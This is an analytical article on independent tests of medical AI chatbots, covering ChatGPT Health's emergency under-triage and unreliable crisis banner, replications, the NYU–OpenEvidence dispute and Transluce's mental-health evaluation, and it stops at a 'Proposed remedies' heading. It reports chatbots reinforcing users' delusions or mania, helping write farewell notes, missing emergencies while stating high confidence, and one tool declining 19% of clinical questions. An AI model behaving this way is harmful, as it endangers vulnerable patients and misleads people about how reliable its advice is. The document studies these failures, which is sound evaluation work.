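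A friend's comment made a measurable difference only in cases where the doctors had accepted two answers. In those cases, it raised the share of responses that differed from the chatbot's usual advice from 3% to 13%, and nearly all the changed advice was still acceptable. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex but had too little data to rule one out. The under-triage rate for Black patients could have been anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than for white patients to 14 points higher.

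### The crisis messages

ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line when a user seemed to be at risk. The researchers tested this with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Each scenario had two versions, making 14 vignettes, and each vignette was run in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes, and in 41 of the 224 responses.

In one particularly worrying pair of vignettes, a 27-year-old man described suicidal thoughts and a method he had considered. The banner appeared in all 16 variants when he gave only his symptoms, and in none when the message also contained normal blood test results. Normal blood tests are no reason to think that a suicidal person is safe. In both versions the chatbot advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's doctors accepted, but someone in crisis may need to talk to a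 person that night.

The study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, also made a stronger claim. In Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), he described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts don't support this well. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 (24%) when the patient had active thoughts but no method. It appeared least often, in 2 of 32 (6%), when the patient had only passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. All 16 came from one scenario and all 23 from another. The banner was clearly unreliable, but seven scenarios are too few to show that it was less likely to appear when the danger was greater.

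### Where the 52% comes from

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes. The vignettes covered two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
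| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the danger signs in its explanations but discounted them because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

We learn much less from 16 responses to one vignette than we would from responses to 16 different emergencies. Suppose a teacher sets a pupil four sums and repeats each one 16 times, changing only the name of the child in the question. If one sum requires long division and the pupil can't do it, the pupil will get about 16 wrong answers, but the teacher will have learned only that the pupil can't do long division.

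Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per case and *ρ* measures how similar the responses to one case are, from 0 (no more similar than responses to different cases) to 1 (identical). With 16 responses per case and the counts in the table, *ρ* is about 0.62 and the divisor is about 10, so the 64 responses count as roughly six independent ones. With three failures in six, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%, compared with 39% to 64% if the 33 failures had come from 64 separate emergencies.

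Repeating the cases was a sensible way to test whether a patient's race or a friend's comment changes the advice, because each vignette serves as its own comparison. But it gives a poor estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies. The researchers accounted for the repetition when they tested the effects of race and the other details, but the abstract reports the 52% without a margin of error.

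The under-triage rate also depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers picked. They later tested four textbook ones (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to hospital in all 128 responses. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Without asthma, the figure was 5 of 160, or 3%. None of these figures is the true rate, because nobody knows which emergencies people bring to the chatbot. The later test took place on January 27, and OpenAI may have changed the model by then.

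Another way to avoid the repetition is to count only the unvaried form of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man with no comment from a friend and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health missed one of those four. This count probably makes the chatbot look more reliable than it is, because the unvaried form of the symptoms-only asthma case happened to be the only one of that case's 16 versions in which it chose the emergency department.

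### The objection to one-letter answers

Every prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of how the product performs in practice. OpenAI also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for longer conversations with follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people could use it at the time, and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

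A company can be expected to object to a bad result, but an anonymous reviewer for the journal had made much the same objection before publication. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), the reviewer wrote that the prompts didn't resemble what a real patient would type, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and then sorting its answers into the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had tried only one prompt template and that fixed answers made the results reproducible. They listed the forced choice as a limitation and didn't run the open-ended test.

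The same reviewer worried that a major claim rested on four emergency vignettes, so the researchers added the textbook emergencies. In the second round of review, the reviewer wrote that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", because most of the variations hardly changed its answers.

A careful reader of the paper can find all of this, but the press release doesn't mention that the cases needing emergency care covered only two illnesses. It says only that there were 960 interactions and that the tool under-triaged more than half of those cases. Healthcare Brew then reported the 52% as a share of cases. Anyone who read only the news would reasonably have assumed that the study tested dozens of different emergencies.

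Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, easy. They reason that real patients leave things out, so a chatbot that fails with complete and orderly information is unlikely to do better without it. This is plausible, but their own emergency cases don't support it. ChatGPT Health missed ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses when it had the laboratory results and in none when it had only the symptoms. The results may have made the illness look mild. The difference could be a coincidence with so few cases, but it is a reason not to assume that ChatGPT Health would do worse in real conversations.

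### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The team, based in Australia, includes Enrico Coiera, who had criticised Babylon's chatbot test in 2018. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they gave the 60 vignettes, without variations, to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

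They used four formats. The first was the original prompt. For the second, they deleted only the instructions about how to answer. For the third, they rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, with the same facts, and let the model answer freely. For the fourth, they used the rewritten message but required the model to answer with a single letter. Two AI models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels.

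| Patient's message | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten | One letter only | 84% | 21% |

For the four emergencies, the under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format, although the medical facts were the same. The format made much less difference across all 60 vignettes. The emergency rates also have the same weakness as the Mount Sinai figure, because each comes from repeated runs of four cases.

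The increase to 50% came from how the AI judges scored conditional advice. When the models could write freely, they often told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they recorded this as "within 24–48 hours" and therefore as under-triage. When the same models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

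In about 60% of all the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% included a question for the patient. Whether a conditional plan is safe depends on the patient. A patient told to check their ketones can do it in five minutes if they have test strips, but might decide to wait until morning if they have run out. Trials with real users, such as Bean and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), are better suited to finding out what patients do.

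### How the replication changed its conclusion

In the title of the replication's first version, the researchers attributed the failures to the one-letter format, "not model capability". They tested five models on 17 new scenarios that AI models had written under a doctor's direction. The five models gave acceptable answers 70% of the time when they could reply naturally to patient-style messages, and 64% of the time under the exam-style rules.

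The gap was even bigger in one asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts in both formats.

When the team ran the original 60 vignettes, much of this reversed. Free text did slightly worse than the original prompt overall and much worse on the emergencies, while the one-letter answer to a patient-style message did best overall. To their credit, Fraile Navarro and colleagues said their earlier claim didn't hold in general and changed the title to "not only model capability". Their correction shows that a second independent team can also overstate a result from a small set of cases.

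OpenAI's objection therefore has only partial support. The format affects the score, but a more natural single message didn't make the models look safer. Nobody in this dispute has tested the situation OpenAI described, in which the chatbot asks questions and the patient answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest testing it with patient answers written in advance, so that every model gets the same ones. OpenAI's own HealthBench also grades a single reply to each conversation, so part of the criticism applies to it too.

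The replication has other limits. Some of its models were newer than the one behind ChatGPT Health in January, so they may have missed fewer emergencies because they were better. The two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models tested, so they may have scored their own answers more favorably. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the researchers can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

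### Whether the asthma patient needed the emergency department

A doctor on the replication team checked a sample of the free-text answers and disagreed with the Mount Sinai doctors about how urgently the asthma patient needed care. If seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours were also acceptable for that patient, ChatGPT Health's under-triage would fall from 33 of 64 responses (52%) to 5 of 64 (8%), so most of the headline figure depends on this one medical judgement.

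The patient was a 36-year-old man who had been wheezing for 12 hours. He had used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, he could blow out air at only 62% of his personal best rate, and the carbon dioxide in his blood was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. The emergency label looks right for that version but is more debatable for the symptoms-only version, which left out both results. All six models in the replication tended to rate the symptoms-only version as less than an emergency, whatever the format.

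The three Mount Sinai doctors agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But all three co-wrote the study, and they worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had compiled. Their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, though it is weaker evidence that other doctors would have made the same decisions.

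Still, neither the format nor the disputed label fully explains ChatGPT Health's result, because other systems did better on the same cases. The six models in the replication under-triaged 17% of emergency responses with the original prompt, though they were tested only on the unvaried vignettes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) cites a run of the same benchmark on OpenEvidence, which under-triaged 12.5%. At the time, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. It was probably worse than the alternatives on these four vignettes, but four are too few to show how much worse it was in general.

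### Psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues' own study used many more emergencies. It had 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote them to the researchers' specifications, and a psychiatrist checked them all. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each vignette into a message from a patient or relative, and 15 chatbots chose a level of urgency. The main runs took place in March 2026.

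The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 responses to emergency cases, or 5.5%. The researchers gave a range of 1.8% to 15.9%, which accounts for the repeated use of the same cases and chatbots. If they had treated all 415 responses as independent, the range would have been about 4% to 8%. In every missed emergency, the chatbot still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

Of 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case required. The chatbots did worst with patients who needed an assessment within a week, choosing the right level only 20% of the time, worse than random guessing among four options. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale and worst at the ends, so that pattern doesn't hold for chatbots in general.

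A chatbot can also keep its rate of missed emergencies low by treating every case as urgent. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more. Some caution is useful, but anxious people may learn to ignore a chatbot that sends them to hospital every week.

The format made little difference in this study. When the researchers removed the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% before. This result differs from Fraile Navarro and colleagues', possibly because a single sentence on when to seek care leaves little room for a conditional plan.

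The chatbots' stated confidence was not a useful warning of errors. They reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed. The Mount Sinai researchers had similarly found that ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

This study has its own problems with realism and independence. The typical message was 564 words long and contained every fact needed for the decision, and few people in a crisis would write one like it. Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes, and pairs rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time, so clinicians would disagree about some of the answers counted as chatbot errors. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund paid for the research, but two authors are Microsoft employees who own its stock, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. Microsoft sells a competing health assistant,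 which wasn't among the 15 chatbots tested.

### Doctors reading whole answers

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four chatbots through their public websites and did not use the four-letter scale. Doctors read the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The questions came from common web searches and were very short, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?"

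The doctors called an answer problematic if it was worse than a qualified specialist would write, and unsafe if it could harm a patient who followed it:

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27% | Between Claude's rate and Llama's |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 (a few answers from 3.0) | 43% | 13% |

Several chatbots suggested giving water to babies, which can kill them. Draelos and colleagues criticize HealthBench because a rubric covers a mistake like that only if its author thought of it in advance. Having doctors read the answers is an advantage here because they can notice mistakes no one anticipated.

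The most common fault Draelos and colleagues found was that chatbots failed to ask the patient for more information when the answer depended on it. The Mount Sinai prompt forbade such questions, so a chatbot that asked them would have broken that test's rules.

With 222 different questions, the results are also much less uncertain than the Mount Sinai emergency figure. GPT-4o's 14% could plausibly be from about 10% to 19%. The grading is weaker, because only one doctor read each answer. In OpenAI's HealthBench data, when one doctor failed an answer for factual errors, a second doctor passed it more than half the time. A second reader might have changed many of the verdicts here too. No doctors answered the same 222 questions for comparison. Draelos and colleagues expect that doctors would give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but they didn't measure it.

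These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers collected nearly all the answers between September and December 2024, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in February 2026. By then, all four companies had released newer models.

### Tests of newer models

More recent models have done better in at least one outside test, though on different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 answers from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk cases, the counts were 4, 8 and 11 out of 50 answers each.

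For ChatGPT-5.5, 4 out of 50 is 8%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19% even if all 50 answers were independent. The 8% rate is far below 52%, but it doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the fault the Mount Sinai team found, because the cases, prompts and product were all different. OpenAI has also since released GPT-6 Astra.

Mount Sinai's researchers said in February that they planned to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of their cases on the current version. A rerun wouldn't be difficult, since five people collected the original 960 responses in three days. But the cases have been public for months and could be in newer models' training data, so a convincing retest would need new ones, preferably with 64 different emergencies instead of four used 16 times each.

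None of these researchers worked for the companies whose chatbots they tested, so readers have less reason to worry that someone picked the cases to make a product look good. But the Mount Sinai study's figure still rests on only four emergency vignettes, its prompts could have been more realistic, and it is unclear what the asthma patient should have done. The figure would have been just as uncertain if OpenAI had run the same test.

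## Can a tester be independent and still get the access it needs?

The Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health without OpenAI's help. They were free to publish a bad result, but they had to collect the responses themselves and had no data on what real users ask. OpenAI has that data and can choose who else gets it. In 2026, two groups of researchers compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models, one without OpenEvidence's help and one with it, and got opposite results.

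### The NYU study

On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a competing assistant for clinicians, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

The products first answered 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public set in the style of the US licensing exam, and then 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench. Finally, they answered 100 questions that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians scored the answers to the clinicians' questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which product had written them.

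The general models came out ahead at every stage. The MedQA and HealthBench scores below are from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the physicians' ratings are from the NYU paper's *Peer Review File*:

| Product | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Between 89.6% and 97.4% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
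| Claude Opus 4.6 | Between 89.6% and 97.4% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summaries | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

Three of the 12 physicians rated each answer. The physicians often disagreed about individual answers, but all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall. The free summaries at the top of a Google search did about as well as the two clinical tools, which were made for doctors.

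The study is weaker evidence about safety. The rates at which physicians flagged harmful content and made-up statements didn't differ significantly between products, but 100 questions are too few to compare rare failures. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, which could be sensible or unhelpful, depending on the question.

### What the journal's reviewers changed

The original study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), didn't include the physicians. It used only MedQA and HealthBench, with older versions of the general models, and GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers.

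An anonymous reviewer objected that an OpenAI model was grading answers to an OpenAI benchmark, and that GPT-5, one of the top performers, also came from OpenAI. No doctor had checked the grades. The reviewer added that the general models' training data might have included both public tests.

The NYU team responded by adding the clinicians' questions and the 12 physicians. They also replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer called this panel a reasonable fix but pointed out that all three graders were also among the models being tested, and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence.

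The final scores partly fit the reviewer's suspicion. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini by almost nine points on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark, but scored slightly lower than Gemini in the physicians' ratings. But Gemini and Claude, which aren't OpenAI models, beat OpenEvidence on HealthBench by at least 14 points. Favouritism towards OpenAI can't explain that gap, although AI graders may give higher scores to a style that all three general models share.

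The HealthBench percentages also mean little outside this study. The NYU team scored GPT-5.2 at 88.0, while OpenAI's own unadjusted score is 60.7. The NYU team used a different selection of prompts and different graders, which probably explains much of the difference.

### OpenEvidence's charges

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It accused the researchers of ignoring contamination and of hiding a conflict of interest.

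Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, quotes OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, as saying that the general models had the test questions and answers in their training data, while OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on them. The company also objected to HealthBench's scoring. Kucharski relays its example of an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. If that example is accurate, OpenEvidence lost marks for something that doesn't affect patient safety.

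Contamination is a good reason to discount the MedQA and HealthBench results, but it doesn't explain the physicians' ratings, because the NYU clinicians' questions had never been public. OpenEvidence replied that the researchers hadn't explained how they selected those questions, which is a fair criticism of a set of only 100 questions.

OpenEvidence has been less strict about its own scores. In July, Nadler said the company wouldn't give researchers access to run multiple-choice benchmarks. In September, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA. Readers who accept OpenEvidence's June criticism of MedQA should give that score little weight too.

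The conflict-of-interest charge concerned a possible rival product. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports OpenEvidence's claim that the NYU authors had asked for a programming interface to power an in-house medical AI, and that "this paper coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as NYU and the journal required. He declined to comment further.

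The researchers first submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, more than six months before publication. That may undermine the company's account, depending on when it refused the request. Even if the researchers followed every disclosure rule, a hospital that builds tools on general models has some interest in showing that those models are good enough. Readers should know about that interest, but it doesn't show whether the 12 physicians, who didn't know where each answer came from, rated the answers wrongly.

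### The opposite result, with the company's help

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence asked another group of academics to run a new comparison. The group posted its results less than two weeks later.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that US physicians had asked on OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14. An AI model slightly reworded the questions to protect privacy. The raters were 149 physicians in 36 states. Each saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without the products' names, and chose the better answer on five measures.

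The main result for each measure is a win difference, the percentage of comparisons a product won minus the percentage it lost. For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a difference of 30.3 points. In the other 40.3% they saw no difference. Averaged over the three rivals, these were OpenEvidence's results when physicians saw the answers without citations:

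| Measure | OpenEvidence's win difference |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25 points |
| Verifiability | 26 points |
| Clinical usefulness | 30 points |
| Completeness | 31 points |
| Quality of sources | 39 points |

OpenEvidence's 25-point lead on accuracy reflects how often physicians rated its answers better, so it doesn't mean that 25% more of its answers were correct. Many of the wins were for answers that a physician called only "somewhat better". When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, the lead fell to about 10 points. The median physician took about two minutes per comparison, enough time to form an impression of two answers but not to look up their claims.

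OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out, emailed the physicians and paid those who took part. None of the authors is affiliated with the company. Three of them wrote the statistical plan in advance, and Feng did the analysis without knowing which product was which.

The academics seem to have had limited time to shape the project. Palmer says OpenEvidence approached them on about June 15, and Feng and colleagues report that the company began emailing physicians on June 16.

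OpenEvidence emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed it. About half had accounts with the company. Account holders preferred OpenEvidence more strongly, giving it a 34-point lead on accuracy, compared with 23 points among physicians without accounts. OpenEvidence still led among non-users, but those who answer an email from an AI company may not be typical.

### Comparing the studies' independence

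The five questions about independence show where the two studies differ:

| Question | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the cases? | The researchers, from two public benchmarks and their own hospital | OpenEvidence collected them from its own users, under a plan agreed with the researchers |
| Who wrote the criteria? | OpenAI's physicians for HealthBench, the NYU team for the clinicians' questions | The researchers and OpenEvidence planned the survey together |
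| Who did the grading? | Three AI models for HealthBench, 12 physicians for the clinicians' questions | 149 physicians whom OpenEvidence recruited |
| Who paid? | OpenEvidence's complaint was about NYU's own AI project, not about funding | OpenEvidence paid the physicians |
| Who decided to publish? | The researchers and a journal, after peer review | The researchers, without peer review |

The NYU study was clearly more independent of OpenEvidence. But Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, while the NYU team released only sample questions from its private set. A sceptic can therefore hire new physicians to regrade the answers in the Feng study, which OpenEvidence favours, but can't easily do the same for the NYU study. Ansari and colleagues have already reused Feng's 620 questions in their study of self-preference.

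Publishing the data doesn't remove the company's influence over which questions are in it. OpenEvidence has spent years improving its product for the kinds of questions its users ask. A test made of those questions is realistic for hospitals that want to know how well the product serves its current users, but it favors the product over general models.

### What could explain the reversal

Feng and colleagues suggest several explanations. The questions came from users of different products, and clinicians may take different problems to each. Feng's physicians compared two answers in their own specialty, while NYU's physicians scored each answer separately and, as far as Feng and colleagues know, weren't matched to questions by specialty.

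Oermann told Palmer that NYU's clinicians asked short questions and that OpenEvidence's users asked far longer ones. That may be true on average, but none of the 20 randomly sampled questions that Feng and colleagues printed is much longer than 30 words, and one is just "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". Length alone doesn't look like a convincing explanation.

The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results either, because both groups used HealthBench. OpenEvidence lost badly on it in the NYU study. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence won by 14 points on accuracy and by more on the other four measures. AI models applying a rubric could easily favour different answers from physicians choosing between them.

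But the grading method can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, since the NYU physicians also preferred the general models. Newer models don't fully explain it either, because both groups tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in the NYU study and lost to it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between February, when NYU last tested it, and June.

How the researchers collected the answers may have made a large difference. The NYU team had to type questions into OpenEvidence's website and copy out the replies. Putting 1,100 questions to two clinical tools takes about 2,200 entries, or 110 hours at three minutes each. Feng and colleagues got OpenEvidence's answers through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program send questions to another. They chose it partly because copying from a website can damage formatting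 or cut off text.

OpenEvidence's lowest rating at NYU was for clarity, at 2.84 out of 4. In physicians' optional notes on low-scoring answers, 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers concerned OpenEvidence. Damaged formatting could have caused this, or the answers themselves may have been harder to follow. Nobody has checked which explanation is right.

The two groups could settle much of this by exchanging materials. Without needing anyone's permission, NYU's physicians could grade the answers that Feng and colleagues published. Feng's team could also run NYU's private questions through the API, if NYU shared them and OpenEvidence allowed the test.

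### A third test

ARISE, a research network that includes doctors at Stanford, was already working on a safety test called NOHARM. The test used more than 1,000 clinical questions from real consultations with specialists and rated how much harm a product's recommendations could do. At first, most of the large clinical AI companies didn't provide an API, so the researchers entered 100 questions by hand and showed each company its own results. They then published their grading rubric, code and some sample cases to reassure the companies.

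OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health took part through APIs. In the July 13 results, these four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The differences among the four were too small to rank them, though Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence.

This is better evidence for OpenEvidence than the study the company helped to run, because ARISE chose the questions and wrote the scoring rules. It also measures harm more directly than a physician's preference between two answers. However, the companies had seen early results before agreeing to the API test, so one that did badly could have stayed out. UpToDate's product isn't in the results, but that doesn't show that its owner, Wolters Kluwer, expected a bad score. Wolters Kluwer says it carefully evaluates requests for API access.

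Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would grant future access "case by case", and only if it could be "very vocal about giving them notes about how to do this properly". A developer's advice can catch a broken setup before the results come out. But a researcher who needs the company's agreement for the next study has a reason to accept bad advice too.

### Transluce's mental health evaluation

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tried to get companies' cooperation without giving up control of the test. On August 31, 2026, it published an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The evaluation covered 77 model variants from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek.

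Its researchers created 157 simulated users and had them hold more than 50,000 conversations with the models, about four per user with each variant. Automated judges then looked for 14 kinds of behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user reach another person. More than 30 clinical experts helped define these behaviours and check the definitions.

OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and Transluce used it to make the simulated users more realistic. This addresses the problem with the Mount Sinai prompts, which didn't read like messages from patients. But the companies chose what to supply, and an outsider would struggle to notice if they left out an important kind of conversation.

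The results for newer models were mostly encouraging. These models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining problems often arose when a model treated a crisis as a practical task. For example, some models still helped with creative writing when details suggested that the piece was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped write farewell notes.

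A rate of 36% is still high for any model that people in a psychotic episode might use. Transluce deliberately included difficult cases, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often chatbots reinforce delusions in ordinary use. As with the repeated emergencies in the Mount Sinai study, we learn less from 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users than we would from conversations with 50,000 different people.

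Transluce has an independence and transparency policy. It published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so readers can see what rights the companies had. It also disclosed the evaluation's working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for independent testing, and released the transcripts and the judges' decisions. Feng and colleagues disclosed OpenEvidence's role, but publishing the agreement template goes further, and other testers should do the same.

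### Why an app can differ from its API

Most outside testers use an API because it's much faster than typing into an app. An app such as ChatGPT may use the same model, but it adds hidden instructions and may add search, memory of earlier conversations and safety filters. It can also show content that isn't part of the model's reply.

For example, testing the model through an API would not have shown that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner was unreliable, because the banner is part of the app.

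Testing through an API can also make a product look worse than it is, because the tester might count a dangerous reply that a filter in the app would have blocked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study differences between the apps and the API. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models weren't generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API.

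That result makes API tests more credible for the behaviours Transluce measured, but it may not apply to triage or drug advice. Transluce couldn't check older models this way because their developers had removed them from the apps, so its figure for GPT-4o may differ from what users experienced in 2024.

The same caution applies to the OpenEvidence dispute, because both groups tested the general models through APIs, with settings that a doctor using ChatGPT wouldn't have. Feng and colleagues tested the June 15 API version of OpenEvidence, which had no version number. A company could give testers a better model than the one its users get. Nothing suggests that OpenEvidence did, but testers could rule it out by entering 50 of the same questions on the public website and comparing the answers.

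### Four things a tester needs

Access and independence are easy to confuse, because a tester with generous access can look independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a framework from November 2026, separates four conditions:

- **Power** is control over the test. It includes control over the design (what to test and how to score it) and over the resources, such as computing, data, money and the connection to the model.
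- **Access** concerns the terms on which a tester can use those resources, including how long the permission lasts and whether the provider can withdraw it.
- **Adequacy** means that the test is rigorous enough and fits the setting it is supposed to inform.
- **Independence** means that the tester can choose what to test, publish the results, and repeat the test later without anyone's approval.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues applied their framework to 12 African AI projects and to joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In one joint test, Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud, but there is no record of it running the models. Canada also has no documented role in running models, so the problem isn't limited to poorer countries. In the African projects, testers who controlled only the test design never had more than partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this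 follows partly from how they define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

They didn't study health AI companies, but their distinctions fit the OpenEvidence dispute well. The NYU team controlled the design and could publish freely, but its poor access limited the size of the test and may have distorted the answers. Feng and colleagues had better access and far more physicians, but OpenEvidence controlled the questions and the recruitment. Transluce had good access and controlled the design, but it would need the companies' agreement to study their apps in the same depth again.

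Depending on a company for access can affect a researcher's results even if the company censors nothing. A researcher who hopes to test next year's model may describe this year's failures a little more gently, or choose a less awkward subject. Nobody outside the team could detect this from the published paper.

### Who funds the testers

Money creates a similar dependence. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, found that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science.

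METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, shows why funding is hard to separate from access. It gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI companies it works with give it computing credits, according to a Tech Policy Press article on White House plans to vet AI models. Credits are less worrying than a fee that depends on the result, but a company can still stop giving them. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, argues that METR's efforts to find a wider range of donors didn't end its dependence on AI companies, because they still choose whether to give it access to unreleased models.

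Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute to promote independent audits, made the same point to Fortune (2026), saying that companies have "no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". Most outside testers of health AI are in a weaker position than METR because they often work at universities on temporary grants, with doctors who test chatbots between shifts.

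### Proposed remedies

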